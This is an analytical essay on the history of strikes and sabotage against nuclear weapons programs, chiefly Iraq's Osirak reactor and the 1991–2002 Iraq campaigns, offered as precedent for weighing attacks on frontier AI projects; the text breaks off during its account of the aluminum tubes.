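# Strikes and sabotage against weapons programs as precedents for stopping AI projects

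## What a preventive attack is and how its effect is measured

A preventive attack on a weapons program is one state's use of force to keep another from acquiring a weapon. Since the 1940s states have used commandos, aircraft, computer code and assassins in such attacks, mostly against nuclear programs. Since 2023 some writers have proposed similar attacks on projects to build dangerous artificial intelligence. The nuclear cases are the nearest thing to evidence of how those attacks would turn out. Did states gain time by attacking weapons programs, and would they gain time by attacking AI projects?

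Bombing is only one means of preventive attack. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, groups together limited military strikes, cyberattacks, electronic warfare, assassination and sabotage, whether the target is a building, a shipment or a scientist. A kinetic strike is an attack with bombs, missiles or drones, as opposed to sabotage by software or by insiders.

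Preventive and preemptive attacks differ in how soon the attacker expects the threat. A preemptive attack hits an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's air attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian divisions had massed in the Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. A preventive attack targets a threat that may arise later. When Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, the reactor had not started up. Governments argue over the label because international law leaves more room for preemption. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer notes in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (International Security, 2011) that defenders of the Osirak raid call it preemptive, and therefore lawful.

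Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that the ones that delayed a program came well before any bomb was imminent. That is also when an attack is hardest to justify legally. A state that attacks ten years before a possible bomb may never learn whether it succeeded, whereas an air force that preempts an invasion learns within days.

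### How a state obtains fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others in a chain reaction. In practice, this material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either one takes large plants and usually years, so attackers tend to target this step. Both are made starting from natural uranium, of which only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not.

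Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, fast rotors in which the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One centrifuge changes the mixture only slightly, so engineers connect many into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas further. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, gives the usual thresholds. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as directly usable in weapons, and weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 percent.

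Most of the enrichment work is done at the low end of that scale. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment it is one in five, so the plant has already removed about 135 of the 139 unwanted atoms and done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent. If somebody moves a stock of partly enriched uranium before an attack, that work is preserved even if the centrifuges are destroyed.

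Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and technicians then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. A state that wants plutonium for weapons needs a suitable reactor, fuel for it and a reprocessing plant. A reactor is hard to hide because it is conspicuous to build and gives off a lot of heat. The centrifuges that enrich uranium can stand in an ordinary-looking hall or under a mountain, so a state that switches from plutonium to enrichment becomes harder to watch.

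The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough for a weapon and calls this a "significant quantity". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as a minimum, because it allows for losses in manufacture and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. The IAEA plans its safeguards around this quantity, including the inspections and accounting it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material. If the quantity for plutonium were halved, inspectors would have to come about twice as often.

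A program that has obtained the material by either route must still turn it into a bomb. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005) lists the remaining requirements: explosive lenses that compress the core evenly, a device that releases neutrons at the right instant, and a design small enough for an aircraft or missile to carry.

### What goes into a frontier AI model

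A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Training starts with random weights. Chips repeatedly run the model on text and other data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Later, the developer has the model attempt tasks and reinforces whatever led to success.

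An AI developer needs specialised chips, tens of thousands of them or more, and a data center with the electricity and cooling to run them. These supply compute, the processing capacity used to train a model and then to run it. The developer also needs data and algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the recipe for training it. As algorithms improve, a given level of performance takes less compute, which is called an increase in algorithmic efficiency. The developer also needs staff, who know a good deal that nobody has written down. All of this produces the model's weights, which are also an input to the next round, since developers build on existing models and use them to write code and produce training data.

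Chips, power lines and buildings are heavy objects at particular locations, while weights, code and most data are files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, and a copy works as well as the original. Enriched uranium can't be copied, so a program that loses a kilogram has to enrich another.

### Counterfactual delay

The measure of success is the counterfactual delay, which is the date a program reaches its goal after an attack minus the date it would have reached it without one. The delay is negative if the attack brought the goal closer. For a nuclear program, the goal is normally the first usable bomb. For AI, an analyst has to specify a level of capability and whose project counts, because several developers may be working toward the same level.

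The delay an attack causes is the time between when a program would have produced a weapon without the attack and when it produces one after it. This cannot be observed directly, because at most one of the two dates is known. Often neither is, since a war, a deal or a change of mind can end a program first. Observers can see how many months it takes to get a wrecked facility running again, but this repair time is easily mistaken for the delay. The delay itself has to be reconstructed from documents, memoirs and engineering estimates, and the results vary widely. For the Osirak raid, they range from 15 years, the upper figure that former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak gave in 2002, to no substantial delay, as Reiter concluded.

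Comparing attacked programs with those that were left alone does not solve the problem. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted just two peacetime strikes between 1941 and the time of writing, and found that states rarely strike without a history of violent conflict with the target. A government with recent wars behind it and an enemy willing to bomb it has reasons to hurry, so its program would probably have moved at an unusual pace even without an attack.

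It helps to take the effect of an attack apart into capacity destroyed, effort changed, technical route changed and outside visibility lost.

Destroyed capacity is the easiest effect to photograph, but the delay it causes depends on what survives. Braut-Hegghammer argues that a state which has mastered the technology rebuilds faster than one still doing its first research. The delay also depends on whether the destroyed plant was the program's bottleneck. If a state is six years from having enough fissile material and ten years from a working bomb design, setting back enrichment by two years does not delay the bomb. A strike can also reduce foreign help. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that it can stigmatise a program and frighten off its suppliers, which satellite pictures do not show.

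Effort means the money, people and political priority given to a program, and an attack can raise or lower it. The leadership may decide that it needs a deterrent against the next raid, or that the bomb has become too expensive. Braut-Hegghammer expects attacks to discourage mainly states with little nuclear infrastructure. If a state can already make fissile material, its past spending and the officials with a stake in the program make it more likely to continue, and an attack may speed things up. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and the record supports little more than that because, by her count, there had been only three attacks of the limited kind she had in mind.

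An attack that forces a country to change its technical route to a weapon can both spur the country's effort and slow its progress. *Revisiting Osirak* reports that the 1981 raid set off a covert Iraqi weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower path to the bomb.

Losing sight of a program changes what the attacker knows about its finishing date, though it does not in itself move that date. It can also leave a second attack with nothing to hit, because an air force cannot target a site it does not know about. Braut-Hegghammer warns that destroying the known plant can give outsiders a false sense of security. Information about nuclear programs also goes out of date quickly. In July 2025, weeks after strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched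 uranium within a month. It also offered to discuss how its inspectors might return to the attacked sites.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical bomb program has 10 years of work left at its present effort. A strike destroys everything it hits, and replacing the lost facilities will take 3 years of work, so 13 years of work remain. If the government then raises its effort by half, the program will finish in about 8.7 years (13 divided by 1.5), about 16 months sooner than it would have without the strike.

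If the effort stays unchanged, the program needs 13 years, and the attacker has gained 3. The physical damage is the same in both cases.

With W for the years of work left, D for the years of work that the strike adds, and k for the factor by which the strike changes the speed of work, the counterfactual delay is (W + D) / k − W. The attacker breaks even when k equals 1 + D/W, here 1.3. An increase in speed of 30 percent cancels the strike. The outcome is sensitive to assumptions that look minor:

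| What happens after the strike | Years to the goal with the strike | Years without it | Counterfactual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort stays the same | 13 | 10 | +3 |
| Effort and speed rise by half | 8.7 | 10 | −1.3 |
| Effort rises by half, speed by only a fifth | 10.8 | 10 | +0.8 |
| Speed rises by half, but would have done so anyway | 8.7 | 6.7 | +2 |
| The government loses heart and speed falls by a fifth | 16.3 | 10 | +6.3 |

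The third row shows why budgets can mislead. Raising a program's budget by half seldom speeds it up by half, because new staff need training and some steps cannot run in parallel. A jump in spending after an attack shows that the government cared more about the program, but the program may still have lost time. Historians tend to disagree about the fourth row. If the government was going to expand the program anyway, the expansion does not count against the strike, and what looked like an acceleration was actually a two-year delay. Settling the question requires knowing what the leadership intended before the attack.

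D is unlikely to stay at 3 when the target is close to a bomb, because by then the state has trained engineers, working designs and perhaps a stock of enriched material in a tunnel. If D did stay at 3, the formula would favour striking late, since a target with only 2 years of work left would have to work two and a half times as fast to finish on time. But if the state can replace its losses with six months of work, it only has to work 25 percent faster, and by Braut-Hegghammer's argument such a state is especially likely to make the extra effort.

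## The 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor

Iraq bought its first reactor, a small research machine, from the Soviet Union in the 1960s. In 1969 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), renouncing nuclear weapons and accepting inspections. It began seeking much more foreign help after 1974. That year India tested a nuclear device, the Shah of Iran announced several power reactors, and higher oil prices gave Baghdad money to spend, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Program*. Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that, by Reiter's account, could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold it a 70-megawatt Osiris-class research reactor, which the French named Osirak, for Osiris and Iraq. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

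### Sabotage, killings and an Iranian air raid

Israel first pressed France to cancel the sale and leaked alarming stories about the reactor to the press, but neither worked. In early April 1979, three days before the reactor's core was due to leave for Iraq, intruders got into the plant at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, and set off explosives attached to the core. The French suspected the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and Reiter attributes the explosions to Israeli agents without qualification.

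Accounts of the resulting delay conflict. Time's *Attack* reported that the damage held up delivery by two years. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that the attempt to destroy the core failed, and that success would have set Iraq back years. Even if Time was right about the delivery, the reactor may have been delayed by much less than two years, because a core that arrived on schedule would have had to wait for the reactor building to be finished. Construction in Iraq began only in 1979, according to a history by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, reprinted as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

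In June 1980 Yahia el-Meshad, the Egyptian engineer who led Iraq's program, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel. Unknown killers also murdered two Iraqi engineers, and bombers hit the offices of French and Italian suppliers. The suppliers kept delivering, and Ramberg concludes that the killings had no material effect. Meanwhile, Saddam himself jailed two senior people, the scientist Hussain al-Shahristani over alleged links to a banned party and the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar for complaining about that arrest.

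Iran made the next attempt, about a week after Iraq invaded it. According to a Wilson Center chronology of the war, Iranian F-4 jets bombed Osirak on 30 September 1980, during a raid on a power plant near Baghdad, and did minimal damage. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for several months, saying the site was unsafe.

The Israeli cabinet was by now debating a raid of its own. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had also taken over the defense ministry, and *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) points out that this reduced the dissent ministers heard. Even so, at a meeting on 14 October 1980, the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, questioned whether Iraq could build a weapon at all. The reactor had not yet started up, but *Time* reports that the discussions were partly a response to intelligence that Iraq might start making two or three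 small weapons within a year.

Israel knew much more about the reactor building than about Iraq's nuclear program. Its agents had obtained the engineering blueprints, and its analysts had worked out where the core would sit under the dome. A senior officer told The Jerusalem Post, in *IAF intelligence Iran beefing up air defenses*, that an internal air force study had found that the intelligence was partial and that nobody could predict how much damage the strike would cause.

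Begin wanted to attack before the reactor started up, so that the bombs would not scatter radioactive material. On 7 June 1981, after several postponements, eight Israeli F-16s escorted by F-15s crossed Saudi airspace and destroyed the reactor in under two minutes. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States delayed delivery of more F-16s to Israel for a few months.

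The bombs wrecked the containment vessel and the control room, according to *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment held by the National Security Archive. But two IAEA inspectors who visited later in 1981 found the radioactive material intact in an underground cellar, according to a British diplomatic telegram summarised in NonProArchive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023). Iraq therefore kept the roughly 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel that France had delivered in 1980, and in 1990 it planned to use that uranium in a bomb.

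### What the reactor could have produced

To make plutonium in Osirak, the Iraqis would have had to add uranium to it. The more productive method was to replace parts of the core with 15 to 20 elements of uranium and surround the core with a blanket of the same material. A reactor cooled with ordinary water makes plutonium slowly because it has few neutrons to spare. The estimates that Reiter collects still differ widely:

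| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Years to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983, without a blanket | 1 kg | 8 |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 |
| French officials | 4 kg | 2 |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 1 |
| CIA, 1983, with a blanket | 10 kg | 0.8 |

The last column shows the IAEA's 8 kilograms divided by each estimate. Other estimates are not in the table. Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection. Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 article Reiter considers the best defense of the raid, assumed 25 kilograms a year.

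The two CIA figures largely explain the range of estimates. The same reactor could make 1 kilogram of plutonium or 10, depending on whether its operators surrounded it with a uranium blanket. The CIA analysts strongly believed that Iraq would have had difficulty building a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing, so the high figures are most plausible for an operator that no longer has to hide its work. The reactor also had faults that few outsiders knew about in 1981. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge work, wrote in 2004 that its aluminium pipes were flawed and would eventually have needed repairs costing some $25 million.

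The fuel offered a quicker route to a bomb than plutonium. France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is weapon-grade. One load of 12 kilograms contained about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, a little under half of the IAEA's significant quantity, so three loads would have been enough for a bomb. In the late 1970s French engineers developed a substitute called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent, which can run a reactor but cannot form the core of a bomb. Iraq refused it, and since Caramel was not yet on the market, France shipped one load of the original fuel.

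The French took precautions with that fuel, such as irradiating it beforehand, which makes uranium dangerous to handle. They told the United States about these measures in confidence, but it is unclear whether they told Israel. After the raid, France insisted on Caramel for any replacement reactor. It might have done so anyway, because François Mitterrand, who wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become president in May 1981. Reiter found no solid evidence that the raid changed French policy on the fuel.

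### Whether inspectors would have caught a diversion

To make enough plutonium for one weapon, the operators would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods, each a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms, into and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. If the reactor produced 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, as Israel estimated, this would have meant more than three movements a day for a year. At the lower Iraqi estimate, it would have meant about six a week for four years. The operators would also have had to shut the reactor down, rearrange the core to hide the changes and falsify the records.

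French technicians were at the site continuously and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were to come every two to four weeks, and Reiter expects the agency would have installed cameras before start-up. Making plutonium would also have burned extra fuel, which only France supplied. If France had become suspicious, it could have stopped the reactor by ending deliveries.

Several people doubted these safeguards at the time. The best known was Roger Richter, a former IAEA official who testified to Congress after the Israeli raid. They argued that Iraq could invent a pretext to keep inspectors out, as it had after the Iranian raid. It could also black out the cameras and blame the war, or make plutonium between visits. Inspectors might also have had no access to the Italian-built "hot cells", shielded rooms in which technicians can separate plutonium from spent fuel. Reiter answers most of these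 objections by pointing to the French staff, some of whom stayed on when Iraq barred the inspectors in 1980. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Foreign technicians also worked near the hot cells.

He is less convincing about the longer term. The French presence was guaranteed only until 1989, and the detailed inspection plan, including the cameras, did not yet exist when Israel bombed the reactor. Iraq could have run the reactor honestly until 1989 and then sent the French home before trying to make weapons material. But it would still have needed French fuel, and Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that the limited supply of fresh fuel would have ended any such attempt at the outset.

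Iraq deceived the IAEA through the 1980s, but it did so at undeclared sites, which inspectors therefore did not visit. That deception is weak evidence that Iraq could have moved 1,200 rods past French engineers in a declared reactor.

### The secret program, 1981 to 1990

Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Jafar and other scientists after 2003, describes Iraq's nuclear work on the eve of the raid as being in a state of "drift". It lacked consistent political direction, basic organization and any large facility outside safeguards. In a 2010 article that the New Statesman quotes, she wrote that within three months of the raid Saddam had set up a secret weapons program with its own staff, funding and mandate. He took Jafar out of detention in September 1981 to work on it and later run it. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel in future without a deterrent, and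 that the goal was now to build a bomb in secret.

Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the NPT. He argued that if Iraq left, everyone would take it as proof of its intentions. As a member, Iraq could let inspectors confirm that Osirak was a ruin while the real work went on elsewhere. KGB advisers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise factories, to block the heat that reconnaissance would pick up, and to build walls that blow outwards and leave the building's frame standing.

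Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are uncertain because they come partly from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whose reliability other insiders dispute, and Reiter gives no dates for them. The growth was probably slow at first. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988, and the strain left only limited money for nuclear research, according to the National Security Archive's history, as reprinted by Shafaq News.

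Iraq also tried to replace the reactor. Talks with France dragged on, partly because the Iraqis could not settle on a site or a fuel, and France eventually declined. In 1985 Iraq began Project 182, a secret project to build a reactor for making plutonium. The reactor was to use heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water, but Iraq could not produce it. The project was still at the stage of theoretical studies when Iraq dropped it, reportedly in 1988, because enrichment was competing for the same resources.

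Enrichment took most of the effort. The Iraqis began with electromagnetic separation, which shoots electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so the two kinds of uranium land in different collectors. The method had worked for the United States in the Second World War but uses enormous amounts of electricity. The Iraqis later turned to centrifuges, using West German technology. Iraq bought a Yugoslav-built separation plant, a Japanese high-speed camera and a German X-ray machine for studying explosions, and uranium from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. The CIA's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq* (1981) had wrongly predicted that suppliers would hold back after Saddam's talk of an Arab bomb.

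When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a thousand. Jafar estimated that the thousand would have been running by 1993 or 1994 and that Iraq would then have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more every year from 1997.

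After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Saddam ordered engineers to take a faster route to a bomb. They were to build about 50 centrifuges, use them to bring some 14 kilograms of uranium from 80 percent enrichment up to weapon-grade, and add the 12 kilograms of French fuel that had survived the raid. Some UN inspectors later thought this could have produced an explosive device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because the scientists still had to make the uranium gas for the centrifuges, build the machines and finish the bomb design. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work, and inspectors uncovered most of it afterwards.

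### How much time the raid bought

Based on Jafar's and Albright's accounts, Iraq would have had a bomb around 1995 if it had not gone to war over Kuwait and its designers had finished in time. Anyone who judges the raid's effect is also assuming a date by which Iraq would have had a bomb without the raid.

Ehud Barak's upper figure of 15 years for the delay implies that Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb in about 1980, before the reactor was complete. It makes sense only if it includes the effects of the 1991 war and the inspections that followed, which the raid did not cause. Ford credits the raid with a delay of at least five to ten years, which implies a bomb between 1985 and 1990. Shortly after the invasion of Kuwait, the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reported a similar claim from Israeli specialists, who believed that without the raid Iraq would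 by then have had enough plutonium for weapons.

Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the US National Security Council, makes a more modest claim. He argues that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough for it to enter the Gulf War without a bomb, and that the war kept it from ever getting one. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary at the time, thanked the Israeli pilots in 1991 for making the American campaign easier. Pollack is right that even a small delay can be decisive if something else ends the program in the meantime. But nobody in 1981 could have planned on Saddam invading Kuwait, and his argument holds only if Iraq would have had a weapon by January 1991 without the raid.

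The Iraqis themselves estimated that the reactor would produce 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. At that rate, a reactor started in 1982 would have yielded 8 kilograms by about 1986, if no one noticed. The scientists would then have needed a working bomb design. By 1990, a much larger staff had still not finished one for either plutonium or uranium. These design problems would have delayed Iraq with or without the raid, so the absence of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the raid succeeded, though Tamsett takes it as proof.

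Tamsett is more convincing when he says that enrichment was a hard route for Iraq. He suggests that without the raid, Iraq could have spent the same money on secret plutonium reactors. But the only such reactor Iraq is known to have planned is Project 182, which it probably began because it had lost Osirak. Iraq planned to use pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from Osirak in the new reactor.

Reiter concludes that the raid did little to slow Iraq and may have brought the bomb closer. He argues that Osirak would have produced little or nothing usable under inspection, so losing it barely set Iraq back, while the raid gave Saddam a reason to spend far more and to work where inspectors could not see. His argument is weakest in assuming that Iraq would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace. Saddam had repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that he needed nuclear weapons to confront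 Israel. He also had Iran to deter, and after 1988 he no longer had a war with Iran to pay for. If he would have expanded the program a few years later anyway, the raid sped it up by a few years at most. Reiter concedes that effective inspections might eventually have driven Iraq into secret work. He thinks the raid probably made this happen sooner, but there is no way to tell by how much.

Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid both started Iraq's weapons program and put it on a slower path. A US intelligence assessment from October 1979 supports the first claim, since its analysts thought Baghdad might not yet have a fixed plan for acquiring weapons (National Security Archive, 1979). The official American investigation after 2003, quoted in Lewis's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), likewise found that losing the reactor and failing to replace it compelled Iraq to pursue enrichment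 in greater secrecy by the mid-1980s.

How much time Iraq lost by having to enrich uranium depends on whether it could ever have produced plutonium at Osirak, which would have been faster. If French technicians and a fuel cutoff would have stopped plutonium production there, Iraq lost no time, and Braut-Hegghammer's account leads to nearly the same conclusion as Reiter's. If Iraq could have cheated, the raid did delay it, but by less than the Israeli figures, because Iraq's bomb design was unfinished. Braut-Hegghammer's reading fits the evidence better than the other two because it explains both Saddam's early talk of a bomb and the disorder of his program before 1981, but it does not provide an estimate of the delay in years.

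American analysts disagreed at the time about the raid's effects. In an August 1981 assessment quoted in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (The Independent, 2021), the State Department called the setback temporary and suggested that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a weapon. The CIA wrote two years later that the setback was significant but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. The CIA's judgment is some evidence against the idea that the raid changed Saddam's mind, but Iraq's main nuclear effort was hidden from the agency.

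### How far to trust the scientists

Much of the case that the raid backfired rests on what Iraqi scientists said afterwards. Lewis, an arms control scholar, found that they all said Osirak was not part of a secret weapons program and that the push for a bomb began in the days after the attack. Most of them published after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a scientist had good reason to describe his earlier work as legal and to blame the rest on Israel. They had also been colleagues for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

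Outsiders could check what the Iraqi scientists said about the reactor. In *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005), Lewis lists three technical articles that broadly support their account, one by a professor who visited the bombed site and two by IAEA officials, who were also defending their own agency. Claims about motive are harder to check. Jafar is the main witness to what Saddam told him in 1981. Even Reiter thinks Khadduri is probably overstating his case when he writes that the weapons program began only after the raid.

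Hamza is the least reliable of the scientists and gives the most detail. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called him a professional liar. Khadduri and the former inspector Scott Ritter said he had done little weapons work, and Albright, who once wrote an article with him, came to think he exaggerated. Two former senior American officials defended him. His statements also changed. In 1998 he and Albright wrote that the Iraqis had expected to get around the inspectors, but in 2003 he said it was difficult to cheat with that reactor. He also claimed that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 if Israel had not attacked. That would mean a few hundred scientists could have solved design problems that several thousand had not. Reiter relies on Hamza for the claim that in December 1979 Saddam ordered a weapon built in defiance of the NPT. If Saddam did, the other scientists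 are wrong about when the program began.

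## Iraq from 1991 to 2003: a hidden program missed, then a vanished one attacked

When the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991, their master target list contained two nuclear sites: the research complex at Al Tuwaitha, where Osirak had stood, and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. Planners had expanded the list to eight nuclear sites by the end of the war. By October, UN inspectors had found 21 sites involved in the nuclear program. These counts come from the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), led by Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University.

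The planners had plenty of aircraft but did not know where the program was. Western agencies had believed it mostly dormant from the Osirak raid until the late 1980s. By 1990 they knew that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium and judged correctly that it had no bomb yet, but they knew much less about the sites. At Ash Sharqat, Iraq had nearly finished a plant that could have made 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. American aircraft hit it as a suspected missile site. Planners added Al Atheer, where engineers worked on the bomb itself, to the target list only in the last days of the war. Nobody attacked a third site, Al Furat, because analysts had taken it for an ordinary industrial plant, as a Pentagon spokesman admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

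The Iraqis moved nuclear fuel and important machinery out of the known site at Al Tuwaitha and left them in nearby fields, so some very accurate bombs hit nearly empty buildings. Coalition aircraft also did not bomb several warehouses and burial sites that held nuclear material or equipment, according to a CIA report published by the Military Health System as *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*. At the ceasefire, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) counted five of the eight nuclear targets destroyed, two damaged and one still working, but Iraq had more nuclear sites than those eight.

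The coalition flew about 970 strikes against nuclear, biological and chemical targets, most of them chemical, but some 150,000 chemical munitions turned up after the war. The attacks on Iraq's mobile missile launchers were even less successful. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, more than twice as many as Iraq probably owned, but U.S. Air Force analysts could not confirm that any had been destroyed. Many of the reported launchers were decoys or tanker trucks. By contrast, some 280 strikes on the electricity grid shut down most of the supply, because Iraq could not hide or move its power stations.

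### How inspectors dismantled the program

UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms, required Iraq to declare its forbidden weapons and give them up. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear side, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Economic sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq complied.

Iraq at first lied about its nuclear program, declaring on 19 April 1991 that it had no prohibited nuclear material and admitting eight days later only to what it had reported to the IAEA before the war. In the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, David Kay, who led several of the inspection teams, describes almost every detail Baghdad provided as misleading. But these inspectors, unlike their predecessors, could visit undeclared sites, arrive without notice and copy documents, and governments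 gave them satellite images and tips from defectors.

In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks driving away with parts of the electromagnetic separators while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September Kay's team found documents on weapon design in a Baghdad building and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi forces kept the inspectors in the car park for four days. That inspection produced the first conclusive evidence that Iraq was designing an implosion bomb for a missile.

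By mid-1992 inspectors had identified and destroyed more of the nuclear and missile programs than the air campaign had. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, the bombing had no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb. The programs' scientists and engineers had also survived, and shortly after the war, experts quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* warned that Iraq could reassemble them whenever inspections and sanctions ended.

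In the formula for counterfactual delay, the bombs added some years of work, while inspections and sanctions cut the speed of work to almost nothing. A program that has stopped will never finish, even if little of it has been destroyed. The inspectors deserve only part of the credit. Iraq let them in because it had lost a war, and kept letting them in because it wanted the sanctions lifted and feared more bombing. Still, the record shows that bombing alone would have left most of the sites undiscovered and the staff free to start again.

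In the summer of 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed large stocks of weapons, without inspectors present and with poor records. It wanted to hide how much it had owned. When it later said the stocks were gone, it could not prove it.

### Desert Fox and four years without inspectors

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM during 1998. On 16 December the inspectors left Baghdad on American advice, and within hours the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air and missile strikes on about 100 targets. Many were command posts, security headquarters and air defenses, and only a minority were plants that might make weapons.

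American officials estimated afterwards that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile work by at least a year. They could not have delayed a nuclear bomb, since by then Iraq had no program to build one. The strikes also reduced what the attackers could learn about the country. Iraq refused to readmit UNSCOM, and for nearly four years the only nuclear inspectors to enter were IAEA staff who came once a year to check a stock of low-enriched uranium at Al Tuwaitha. The bombing was not the only reason for this loss of access, since Iraq had been obstructing inspections for months before the strikes.

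Doubts grew quickly after the inspectors left. In Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002), a watchdog group reported defectors' claims that Iraq had kept two finished bomb designs. The American agencies were fairly cautious at first, and in December 2000 they still did not believe that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear program.

### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, while Congress was debating a war with Iraq, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal joint judgment that the US intelligence agencies produce. The committee later noted in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* that the agencies had never before written one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies finished this one in less than a month.

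The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002) reported that most agencies believed Iraq had started rebuilding its nuclear program in about December 1998, when the inspectors left. *Key Judgments* estimated that Iraq could make a bomb within several months to a year if it got fissile material from abroad, but would probably need until 2007 to 2009 if it had to enrich its own uranium. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in the nuclear dates.

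They also admitted that they lacked specific information on many important parts of the programs. They believed they were seeing only a portion of the effort and blamed Iraqi deception, citing what inspectors had uncovered after 1991.

The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed on the nuclear question. Its analysts thought Saddam still wanted a bomb but saw no persuasive evidence of a coherent program to build one, and they declined to estimate when Iraq would finish work they did not see happening. They also called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The IAEA later found that documents describing such a deal with Niger were forged.

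### The aluminum tubes

In early 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminum alloy. Such tubes can serve as centrifuge rotors, so UN rules barred Iraq from importing them. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them to enrich uranium, citing the secrecy of the purchase, the high price, and dimensions specified more exactly than seemed necessary for rockets.

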